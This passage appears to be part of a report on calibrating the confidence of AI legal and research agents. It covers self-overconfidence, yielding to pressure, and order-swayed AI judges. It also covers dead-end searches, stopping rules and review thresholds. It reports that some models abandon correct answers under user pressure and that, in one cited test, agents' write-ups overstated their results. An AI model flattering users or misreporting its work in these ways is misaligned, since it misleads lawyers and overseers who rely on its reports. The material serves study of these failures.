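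To reduce overconfidence, Prasad and Nguyen also tried telling the models to think through both why they would win and why the opponent could win. Confidence then rose by only 3.05 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. It rose by 5.7 points when the prompt asked the models to take a third-person perspective, and by 6.7 when it told them they faced a highly skilled debater. The self-criticism prompt is easy to add and worth using, but it mostly stopped confidence from growing, and the final average was still 20 points too high.

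### Confidence in an answer the model has already given

One reason for this stubbornness may be that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They placed an answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They tested all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would presumably never have chosen many of them.

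When models gave their confidence as a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher if the answer was presented as their own than if it was presented as the user's. The gap was 27 points when they chose from a scale of words running from "very low" to "very high". On the percentage scale, it ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the expected calibration error for percentages by 0.18 on average without retraining. This is a large improvement for a change of format, although the models remained overconfident.

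Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, also found that models were too attached to their first answers, but that they lost too much confidence when criticised. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then passed on advice said to come from another model with a stated accuracy. The adviser was fictitious, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. They showed the model its earlier answer in some runs and hid it in others.

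Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer in 32.5% of runs when it could not see the earlier answer and in 13.1% when it could. Yet it also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows. A model that starts at 75% and hears the opposite from an adviser with 70% accuracy should end at

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56,$$

and so should keep its answer. Gemma's confidence typically fell further than this formula implies once Kumaran and colleagues had allowed for the effect of seeing its own answer. Supporting advice caused no comparable overreaction. Which tendency wins in a given conversation depends on details that a lawyer would consider irrelevant, such as whether the earlier answer is still on the screen.

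### Yielding to pressure and to better advocates

In a legal office, a model that yields too easily can do as much harm as a stubborn one, because a partner who dislikes a correct conclusion may talk it into a wrong one. Ma and colleagues tested four small open-weight models by naming a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?" Three of the models changed 50% to 74% of their correct answers on average, while Qwen3-8B changed 17%. When the models were wrong and received a reference note with relevant evidence, they corrected 54% to 64% of their answers. They corrected fewer when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

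Training a model to resist pressure may also make it resist evidence. Ma and colleagues used training to cut one Llama model's yielding rate by 33 points on a set of fact-checking questions, but the rate at which it corrected its errors also fell by about 50 points. Training on both goals at once reduced this trade-off without removing it. A vendor's claim that a product no longer flatters its users is therefore incomplete unless it includes how often the product accepts valid corrections.

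Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used legal arguments to study this problem. They took 15 appellate cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models each wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) decided the cases. Because each model argued both sides, it would win about half the time if its skill as an advocate made no difference.

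All 20 set-ups favored the better advocate. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 90% of the cases, depending on the judge model. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, since a better advocate may raise better legal points. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. But two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments did not rate GPT-4o, the least successful advocate, as low as the judge models did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so the human standard is also uncertain.

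Reversing the order of the two arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of the trials, which no view of the law can justify. Suttle and Lillis also ran a one-sided test in which a model first decided the case without arguments and then read an argument for the party it had ruled against. In some of these tests, the model could see its earlier decision.

| Judge | Wins for the stronger advocate | Result changes with order | Switches after one argument | Switches with its earlier decision in view |
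|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The rest of GPT-5-nano's row suggests that it could not tell the arguments apart, so the figure in the first column makes it look more independent than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched five times as often when it could see its earlier decision, the reverse of the usual tendency to stick to one's own answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, because an argument that follows the model's own decision reads like a user's objection. Showing a model its earlier answer can therefore make it more or less likely to switch, so the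 safest design leaves that answer out.

These cases have no agreed right answer, and the experiment recorded decisions but not confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) fills part of the gap with questions that have right answers. In one condition, the accuracy of judges built on Google's Gemma fell from 61.5% to 28.4% after a debate, while their confidence rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.3%. The order of the arguments affected accuracy here too. One group of Gemma judges improved from 77.0% to 94.8% when the arguments came in their original order, but fell to 29.3% when the order was reversed.

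### Whether several models argue better than one

If a model judges its own arguments poorly, one option is to have several models argue with each other. *LabourCrew* (2026) lists earlier systems with simulated judges, prosecutors and lawyers whose developers reported better decisions or better predictions of criminal charges. One weakness it notes is that these systems only instructed their agents to cite sources, and the software did not restrict what they could cite. A simulated opponent that invents a case could lower confidence in a correct answer.

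*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) compared three multi-agent setups with a single call to the same model, GPT-5-mini. In one, a plaintiff argued for "yes", a defendant argued for "no", the plaintiff replied and a judge decided. In another, three agents revised their answers over two rounds and then voted. In the third, one agent answered a set of critics. The 1,250 yes-or-no questions covered Swiss and international law, Japanese civil law, American tax law, privacy policies and general logic.

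None of the arrangements gave a significant gain overall, although they took between three and nine model calls per question. They disagreed with the single call on 7.5% to 10% of the questions. Since the answer is always yes or no, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree, and the courtroom arrangement was right in 47.0% of its disagreements, the voting agents in 51.9% and the critics in 42.6%. At 10% disagreement, a 47% success rate changes overall accuracy by

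$$0.10 \times (0.47 - 0.53) = -0.006,$$

or about half a percentage point, in the wrong direction.

The disagreements are still useful because the single model was right only about half of the time on those questions, so a law office could refer a question to a person when the two disagree. Steging and colleagues noticed that the extra agents seemed to help most where a text allowed more than one reading. For example, one privacy policy covered "geolocation data" without mentioning WiFi. The single model answered that the policy did not describe collecting WiFi location data, while the courtroom arrangement correctly answered that the broader term included it. This observation comes from reading a sample of the answers, so it needs testing, particularly since the models in Legal Research Bench also struggled with conflicting authority.

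### When the opposing case never appears

All of these experiments give the model a counterargument. A research agent has to find one itself, and its report often contains none. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 questions on contested public issues to commercial search and research products. They call an answer one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. They call a one-sided answer overconfident if a language model rates the confidence of its tone at the top of a five-point scale. The model's confidence scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those of human annotators.

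In August 2025, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided and 15.2% were overconfident. The figures were 63.1% and 5.6% for Perplexity's research mode, 80.1% and 11.2% for Gemini, and 94.8% and zero for Copilot's Think Deeper mode. Copilot's tone kept its answers from being labeled overconfident, but they almost never presented both sides, so a reader who takes cautious wording as a sign of balance would be misled.

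The definitions of "balanced" and "one-sided" are rough. A report with twenty statements for and one against counts as balanced, and one with only neutral statements counts as one-sided. One-sided answers are also partly a result of slanted questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", though clients ask slanted questions too. The figures do not measure calibration, because they are based on a report's tone and not on a stated probability.

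A research agent's work can become one-sided well before it starts writing. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a public research agent the same collection of documents in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing documents first. They scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). After the agent had chosen two documents, the average score of what it had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read leaned a different way from the collection as a whole. By the fourth search, 64% of paired runs had produced different queries, because what the agent read first had affected what it searched for next.

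The resulting report may be one-sided even if every citation is accurate, because the agent has read an unrepresentative sample and may stop before it reaches sources on the other side. Xiao and colleagues devised a statistical correction that brought the estimated balance of evidence 60% closer to that of the whole collection. It requires a known set of documents and a record of how likely the agent was to choose each one, and nobody has either for the open web.

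The café memo could have gone wrong this way. The tool searches for decisions that accept emailed notice, finds some, reuses their wording in its next query, and never finds the supreme court's decision about certified mail. Asking it to reconsider its confidence would achieve little, because it has read nothing that gives it a reason to lower that confidence.

### Arguing both sides before rating confidence

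These results suggest a procedure that a lawyer or analyst can follow with ordinary tools.

1. Get an answer and a probability, and write both down. Fix the exact proposition that the probability refers to, such as "a court in this state would uphold the renewal".
2. Open a new session and ask for the best case for the opposite conclusion, with its own search. Do not show the first answer. Ask specifically for binding decisions, statutes and exceptions that would defeat the proposition, or, in research, for the strongest contrary data.
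3. Do the same for the original conclusion, and keep the two cases similar in length and number of points. Some of the judges that Suttle and Lillis tested favored the side with more arguments and others the side with fewer.
4. Check that the authorities in both cases exist and support the points made, so that an invented decision cannot sway the rating.
5. Open another new session, present both cases under neutral labels, and ask why each side might win before asking for a probability. Repeat this with the order reversed. If the preferred side changes with the order, pass the question to a person.
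6. Compare the new probability with the one from the first step, and identify the authority or fact that accounts for the difference.

No one appears to have tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for each step comes from experiments with different models and tasks. Separate sessions are meant to reduce the influence of seeing an earlier answer, and the separate search is meant to reduce the influence of the first documents found. The new probability may still be too high, as it was after the self-criticism prompt.

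Suppose the tool's first answer in the café case came with 80% confidence. If a search for counterarguments finds the supreme court's decision and the confidence falls to 10%, the change is warranted, and the owner sends a certified letter. If the search finds only a well-written complaint that email is informal and the confidence falls to 40%, the drop is probably a response to rhetoric, and the lawyer should look for authority before changing the advice. If the search finds the decision and the confidence stays at 80%, the lawyer should disregard the figure and read the decision.

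## Why research agents stay in dead ends and how to make them stop

A research agent can reach a dead end when its searches stop returning anything useful, even if it has found no counterargument. It then has to work out for itself that more of the same searches will not help. Agents often fail to do this and keep searching, though some give up too early instead.

### What a dead end costs

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes two agents that tried to identify a bird from clues about an American state. The clues included the height of the capitol, the year the governor married and a border with a region of a neighboring country. The correct answer was the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. The agent GLM 5.1 misread the border clue, decided the place was Uttarakhand in India, and found a way to make every other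 clue fit. After 38 searches, it answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another and found Idaho in 37 searches.

The two runs took about the same number of searches, but by staying with India, GLM 5.1 lost the chance to try anywhere else. It also gave an explanation for every clue, so a reader would see no sign that the search had gone wrong.

Longer dead ends also waste money and time, and they fill the model's context, the text it can consider at once. Across the six agents that Liu and Zhu tested, extracts from search results took up 66% to 85% of the context, while pages the agents chose to open took up 2% to 16%. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent built for research, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because its context overflowed.

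### Long searches that find nothing new

The six agents, all open-weight, answered 830 hard factual questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which contained enough to answer it, so Liu and Zhu could check every search against a known list. They divided each run into episodes, each with one search and any pages the agent opened before the next search. An episode was productive if the agent found a relevant document it had not retrieved before.

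Only 6% to 23% of episodes were productive, depending on the agent. Another 20% to 29% returned relevant documents that the agent already had, and 50% to 70% returned nothing relevant. The productive share was low partly because a question had about six relevant documents on average, so most searches in a long run were bound to find nothing new.

Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, and the stretch after the last new document was 3.0 to 6.1 times as long. The extra searching rarely recovered the missing evidence, because agents tended to find useful documents early or not at all. Between 48% and 64% of the failed runs never retrieved a document containing the answer.

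Agents that searched more did not get better results. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, scored 74.1% with a median of 14 searches per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% with a median of 33. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a document containing the answer, those agents were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%.

Kimi K2.6 jumped to a new angle on 70% of its moves and had the second-best accuracy, so frequent changes of direction don't seem to explain why other agents did worse. Repetition was a worse sign. gpt-oss-120b issued a nearly identical query on 5.0% of its moves, while no other agent exceeded 1.5%. With only six agents, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

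A run may also be long because the question is hard. Liu and Zhu describe the long tail as "rational continuation under failed retrieval", meaning that the agent keeps searching because it still has no answer. It is reasonable for the agent to continue, but much less reasonable for it to keep searching in the same way.

A limit on the number of searches would save money. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping after 20 searches would have preserved 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. These figures are upper bounds, because they assume that an agent cut off early would have given the same answer. A limit also would not help a failing run find what it missed.

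### Evidence that the agent found but mishandled

Some agents fail even when they have the evidence they need. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models on five sets of difficult search questions. For each run, an annotator marked the earliest decision that established the failure and assigned it a single cause.

In 22.8% of the failed runs, the agent never searched for or inspected the key evidence. In the other 77.2%, the main error was in how it handled the information it had. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mismanaging candidate answers, for example by settling on one that matched only the most striking clues or dropping a good one without comparing it with the rest. In another 19.1%, the agent accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question. The retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word in a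 quarter of all failures.

This seems to conflict with the results from Liu and Zhu, who attribute 52% to 64% of errors in five of their six agents to missing evidence. Part of the difference comes from how each study classifies errors. If an agent finds the right candidate but discards it too quickly and never retrieves the document that would have confirmed it, Liu and Zhu would count the error as missing evidence, while Liang and colleagues would count it as a mismanaged candidate. Liang and colleagues also kept only failures whose cause an annotator could identify from the record, and only one person labeled each run, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

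Both kinds of failure matter when someone sets a search budget. Beyond some point, a larger budget changes the causes of an agent's failures more than it changes how often the agent fails. Among the eight models, evidence was missing in 29% to 33% of failures for those that searched least and in 16% to 19% for those that searched most. But the models that searched most mismanaged candidates or ignored conditions in more than half of their failures.

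The agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error, accounting for 45.4% of all tool calls in the failed runs. A monitor that caught the error in time could prevent many of these calls, but the best automated auditor in the study identified the exact step in only 44.9% of runs, even though it was told that the runs had failed.

### Research projects that never restarted

An agent can stay in a dead end for days when its task is a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could not look up the findings, and researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The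 other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from what it was built to handle.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and further resources for experiments. The agents did the engineering well, repairing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the project on tables, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed signals. The agent then went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, each ending in a "weak reject".

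Both agents responded to negative reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, rather than abandoning their approaches and starting again. Each could have launched a subagent with a clean context, and each ended with more than half of its model budget unspent.

The AI reviews were too generous. They were mostly "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change direction. That is possible, but the agents already had dozens of unfavorable reviews and did not act on them.

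Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The instructions also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may explain why one agent turned a failed search into a negative finding. When Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the project on tables, they saw many of the same problems, although this agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days.

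The agents in these projects did at least report their negative results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that required models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Recent leading models achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their write-ups overstated their results. Anyone who commissions such a project needs to see the experimental results as well as the agent's account of them.

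### How many useless results are enough

A single useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, because the query may have been poor. Suppose that 20% of the sources an agent uses are broken and return only useless results. A working source returns a useless result 40% of the time. After $n$ useless results in a row, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the source is broken at

$$\Pr(\text{broken} \mid n) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4^{n}}.$$

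| Useless results in a row | Chance that the source is broken | Chance that the next result is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48.0% |
| 1 | 38% | 36.9% |
| 2 | 61% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 80% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 91% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 96% | 2.4% |

An agent that left a source after one useless result would be abandoning a working source 62% of the time, compared with 4% if it left after five. The best point to stop depends on how many searches a useful result is worth. If it is worth 20, the agent should keep searching as long as the next search has more than a 5% chance of a useful result, which means searching again after the fourth useless result and stopping after the fifth.

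The right number also depends heavily on how hard the question is. If a working source returned useless results 80% of the time, five in a row would mean only a 43% chance that the source was broken, and it would take about 20 in a row to reach 96%. Searches this difficult are common. In Liu and Zhu's study, more than three-quarters of episodes added nothing new even though the search tool worked throughout.

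The formula also assumes that each result is an independent test of the source. Five versions of the same bad query are closer to one test than to five, so an agent should count only queries that differ in substance.

### Agents that judge a source useless and keep using it

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when the evidence indicates they should. Each question required two facts, contained in two of the ten paragraphs in that question's knowledge base. The agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer.

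To simulate a broken source, Zhang and colleagues replaced its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs the source failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, began to fail at the third result, or worked normally. An agent that always left early or always persisted would do badly in some runs.

After each result, the software copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, which left the original run unchanged. The models called a broken source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them also recognized a paragraph with one of the needed facts as useful when it first appeared, so they were not calling everything useless.

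But the models kept searching. After five consecutive useless results, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer on only 1 of 284 questions. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right. Qwen3-8B stopped on 1 of 292 questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, but it still used up all its actions on 29 of 65 such questions.

Excessive optimism about the next search does not fully explain this. Zhang and colleagues also asked three smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favored answering at 595 points, but it did so at only 32.

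It is easy to misread why an agent stops. Useless results accumulate as a run goes on, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action will seem to be responding to a long series of failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step, using what they call a time-matched contrast:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - \Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

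Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In one, the agent judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second useful and the last three useless. If repeated failure makes the agent stop, it will stop more often in the run with five useless results, and $\Delta$ will be positive. If it stops based only on how long it has run, $\Delta$ will be zero. A negative $\Delta$ means that it stops more often when it has already found something useful, which can be sensible.

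Without help, the four open-weight models had values between −0.11 and −0.02. A further analysis separated the effect of earlier useful results from the effect of the current series of failures. In the three smaller models, each additional useless result lowered the probability of stopping by one or two percentage points instead of raising it.

### Prompts that failed and a rule that worked

Zhang and colleagues first tried to correct this with better instructions. When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions and counted down the actions remaining, the three smaller models usually waited until the last action to answer. With a limit of 16, they waited until the sixteenth, roughly doubling their tool calls on a broken source without becoming more accurate.

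Writing the stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent, with $\Delta$ at 0.09 and 0.08, while the other two open-weight models answered early regardless of what they had judged. Even with a running count of useless results shown at every step, $\Delta$ for the smaller models stayed between −0.24 and −0.14. A backup source helped the two Qwen3 models, which usually switched to it promptly, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions.

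The successful method took the decision to stop searching away from the model. After five consecutive results that the model judged useless, the software removed the search tools, so the agent could only answer. This was bound to raise $\Delta$, which rose to between 0.33 and 0.37 for the open-weight models. The more important test is whether it also produced more correct answers, so the table gives the average share of correct answers across the six source conditions.

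| Model | No help | Limit stated in prompt | Rule enforced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | not tested | 59.8% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | not tested | 65.3% | not tested |

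The enforced rule improved every model's score, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 5 could be due to chance because it answered only 100 questions. The accuracy of the judgments also mattered, since the smaller models scored one to three points lower when the software applied the rule to random judgments that were "useless" as often as the real ones. The main results also held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task.

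The rule was about as accurate as a stated limit for three models and much less accurate for Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to answer too early. The rule's advantage is that the stopping point does not depend on how many searches are allowed. An agent that keeps searching until the limit wastes a few searches when the limit is eight, but it could waste hundreds in a long research run.

Unlike real research, this experiment used tiny knowledge bases and mostly small models, and its unrelated paragraphs were easy to recognize as useless. When failed results were on topic but lacked the needed facts, the models were less accurate, judging 76% to 97% of these results useless, though they still usually kept searching.

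The threshold of five also suited sources that recovered after at most three failures. In an additional test, the source recovered after five failures, just as the rule forced the agent to answer. The rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate by 21 percentage points in that test and Qwen3-32B's by 14.

A law office should not force its agent to answer, as the experiment did. The experiment penalized a wrong answer no more than a missing one, so guessing from memory could not hurt the agent's score. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's forced answers, 60% were wrong. In legal work or a research report, the software should instead make the agent try another source or say that the search has failed.

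### Starting again

Restarting can get an agent out of a dead end when a new source is not enough. Liang and colleagues compared several ways of rescuing 213 failed runs by Kimi K2.6. Restarting from the original question fixed 9.4% of them. Returning the agent to the step where the error probably occurred fixed only 5.6% when it was told to reconsider carefully, but 17.4% when it was given a specific diagnosis and repair instructions. The three methods ranked in the same order for a smaller agent, at 5.0%, 4.7% and 10.3%.

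A general reminder probably does worse than a fresh start because the agent still has the text that misled it. A specific diagnosis helps more, if someone can supply one. But these percentages cover only runs that had already failed. A user who doesn't know which runs have failed will also restart some that were right, and may get a worse answer.

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, studied restarts in tasks where a program scores each attempt. In one task, from a programming contest, they took agents whose progress had stalled and either let them continue or erased their history and restarted them with only the best program so far. For a single agent, continuing raised the score by 1.6%, while restarting raised it by 4.5% at about half the cost. For a team of four agents, the gains were 1.4% from continuing and 9.2% from restarting.

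The agents made smaller changes and reasoned less as their sessions grew, and the accumulated history seems to have been the cause. Over the next ten attempts, the median change was 40 lines for agents that had restarted and 6 for those that had continued.

Each comparison is based on three runs, and the gains from restarting varied a lot. Tan and colleagues could also use the automatic score to choose which program to keep. A legal researcher has no such score and must decide which findings are sound enough to carry into a new session.

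### Stopping too early

Any rule that ends hopeless searches will also end some that would have succeeded, and agents already give up too early without one. In another of Tan and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing a change, nearly always after declaring a plateau. One agent said it had "reached the practical limit" at 1,710 cycles. It later reached 1,644, and a team that restarted periodically reached 1,077. The turns without a proposal accounted for about two-thirds of the money spent on the model.

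Some of the prompts Zhang and colleagues tested also made agents answer too soon. When told it could answer from memory, Qwen3-8B did so before seeing any genuine result on 55% of the questions where the source would have recovered after three failures. More reasoning did not prevent this. Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of the questions where the source would have recovered after two failures.

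According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents in the two research projects gave up on individual ideas too quickly and then stayed too long with the weak project that remained. In the project on personas, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method produced some basic positive results. In the project on tables, the agent rejected its early ideas based on small tests with artificial data. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

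In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026), agents trying to improve a computer model of wildfires tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. A separate monitoring program could reject a finished report and send the agent back to work. In one run, the agent then tried more combinations and still concluded that the original model was best. The extra work gave the reader more reason to believe that conclusion. The evidence comes from only a few runs, so it doesn't show how often a second pass would help.

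### When to continue, switch, restart or report failure

These findings suggest the following rules, which no one has tested together. Software or a supervisor should enforce them, because instructions to the agent often fail.

| What the record of the run shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Recent searches have found new relevant evidence, or the series of useless results is still below the threshold | Continue, using a query that differs in substance from earlier ones |
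| The series has reached the threshold and the source fails a test query | Switch to another source |
| The source works, but several distinct approaches have failed or reviewers keep rejecting the basic approach | Restart in a new session |
| A new source and a restart have not helped, or the budget is nearly spent | Report failure |

Developers can set the threshold for abandoning a search by running the agent on questions with known answers and recording how many useless results in a row it gets before it succeeds. The threshold should be a number that few successful searches exceed. Five is a reasonable start for simple lookups, but probably too low for hard questions on the open web. The agent's confidence, measured during the run, could also help determine when to stop if it reliably falls when a search is failing.

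A test query is a search for something the source is known to contain. For example, a lawyer's tool could search a case database for a decision known to be in it. If the decision does not appear, the problem is probably the database or the connection to it. If it does appear, the problem is the queries or the question, and switching databases may not help.

A restarted agent should receive the original question, the facts that someone has checked, and their sources, but not the earlier reasoning or draft. If a reviewer can identify the error, returning the agent to the step where it occurred, with the correction, is better than restarting.

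Before accepting a report of failure, the supervisor should check that the agent tried more than one approach and gave each a fair test. The report should list the sources and queries the agent used and the questions it could not answer. In the café case, the agent might report that it found two appellate decisions accepting emailed notice under supply contracts, but nothing on leases that require certified mail, and that it could not search the state supreme court's decisions. This is less satisfying than a memo with the answer "probably", but it would give the lawyer a reason to search those decisions herself or have the owner send the certified letter before March 31.

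## Deciding what the confidence refers to and how high it must be

An "80%" at the end of the café memo is of little use to the lawyer until she knows whether it is the chance that the citations are accurate, that the advice is sound or that the court will rule as the memo predicts. She also has to decide whether 80% is high enough to act on, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Five claims behind one number

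| Claim | In the café memo | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | True of the statute and both decisions | Looking up the citation |
| The authority supports the point | True | Reading the opinion |
| Nothing required is missing | False, because the memo omits the supreme court's decision | A fresh search, or an expert's list |
| The legal conclusion is sound | False, because the lease requires certified mail | A lawyer's judgment on all the authority |
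| A court will rule this way | Uncertain | The ruling, if there ever is one |

A tool could truthfully report 99% confidence in the memo's citations. The advice is still wrong, though the owner could win if neither side finds the supreme court's decision. A lawyer who read the 99% as the owner's chance of keeping the shop would be badly misled.

Research reports have the same problem. A report may omit the best contrary study even when the source it cites exists and supports the sentence. A sound forecast may also turn out wrong.

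The wording of a claim also affects the probability people give it. In six studies using tort, custody and antitrust cases, Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found that lawyers gave higher probabilities to possibilities described in more detail. A lawyer might put 60% on "the tenant keeps the lease" and more than that on "the tenant keeps the lease because email counts as a writing, because the landlord waived the requirement, or because the court excuses the mistake". The longer version cannot be more likely than the shorter one. Anyone comparing two probabilities should therefore fix the proposition first, including the court and the facts it assumes.

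### Completeness needs its own estimate

Suppose a memo makes 20 claims, each at 95% confidence, and 19 are right. The tool is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. If the memo also omits a binding decision, the count is still 19 out of 20. Expected calibration error and the Brier score are both averages over the scored claims, so neither measures omissions.

Scoring only the claims a tool states can reward it for leaving things out. A tool that is unsure whether an adverse case applies might mention it at 50% confidence, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the case applies. The Brier score is the average of these errors, and lower is better, so if the tool's other claims average 0.05, leaving the case out improves its score.

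A legal research tool should give a separate probability that its memo omits nothing a correct answer needs. An attorney who has listed the required elements beforehand can then check whether the memo is complete. The best models on Legal Research Bench met every requirement on only slightly more than half of the questions, so a tool that routinely reported 95% confidence that its memos were complete would need strong evidence to support that figure.

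Repeated searches give another estimate, that of the "missing mass", the probability that the next observation will be something not seen before. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, going back to Alan Turing, that estimates it as the share of observations that have appeared exactly once. The paper uses this method to show why a model makes errors on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear only once in its training data.

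The same arithmetic could work for authorities. Suppose a tool runs six searches with different wording and finds 40 relevant authorities, counting repeats. If 6 of them turned up in only one search, the estimated chance that the next relevant result will be new is

$$\frac{6}{40} = 15\%.$$

A high estimate of how much relevant law the search has missed is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is weaker evidence that the search is complete. Searches about emailed notice, for example, may all miss the same case because it is indexed under certified mail. The estimate also treats a minor trial court ruling and a binding precedent as equally important. It is better suited to deciding when to stop searching than to assuring a client that nothing was missed.

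### How the cost of an error sets the threshold

Once the claim is clear, the required confidence follows from two costs. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that an answer is right. Let a review by a person cost 1 and a wrong answer that nobody reviews cost $k$, and suppose that a review always catches the error. Accepting the answer unreviewed costs $(1-p)k$ on average, and reviewing it costs 1. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

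$$(1-p)k < 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

If a wrong answer costs 10 times as much as a review, the lawyer should accept an answer without review only when the confidence in it is above 90%. If a wrong answer costs 100 times as much, the threshold is 99%.

Some people count a review as a cost only when the answer was right all along, since a review that catches an error was worth having. The average cost of reviewing is then $p$ instead of 1, and accepting is cheaper when

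$$(1-p)k < p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, in reviews | Threshold if every review costs 1 | Threshold if only unneeded reviews cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 99.01% |

The choice of formula matters mainly when errors are cheap. A law office pays for the lawyer's time whatever she finds, so the first formula describes its budget better.

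The second formula is the same rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for grading language models. They would add an instruction to each test question to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering pays on average when

$$p > (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

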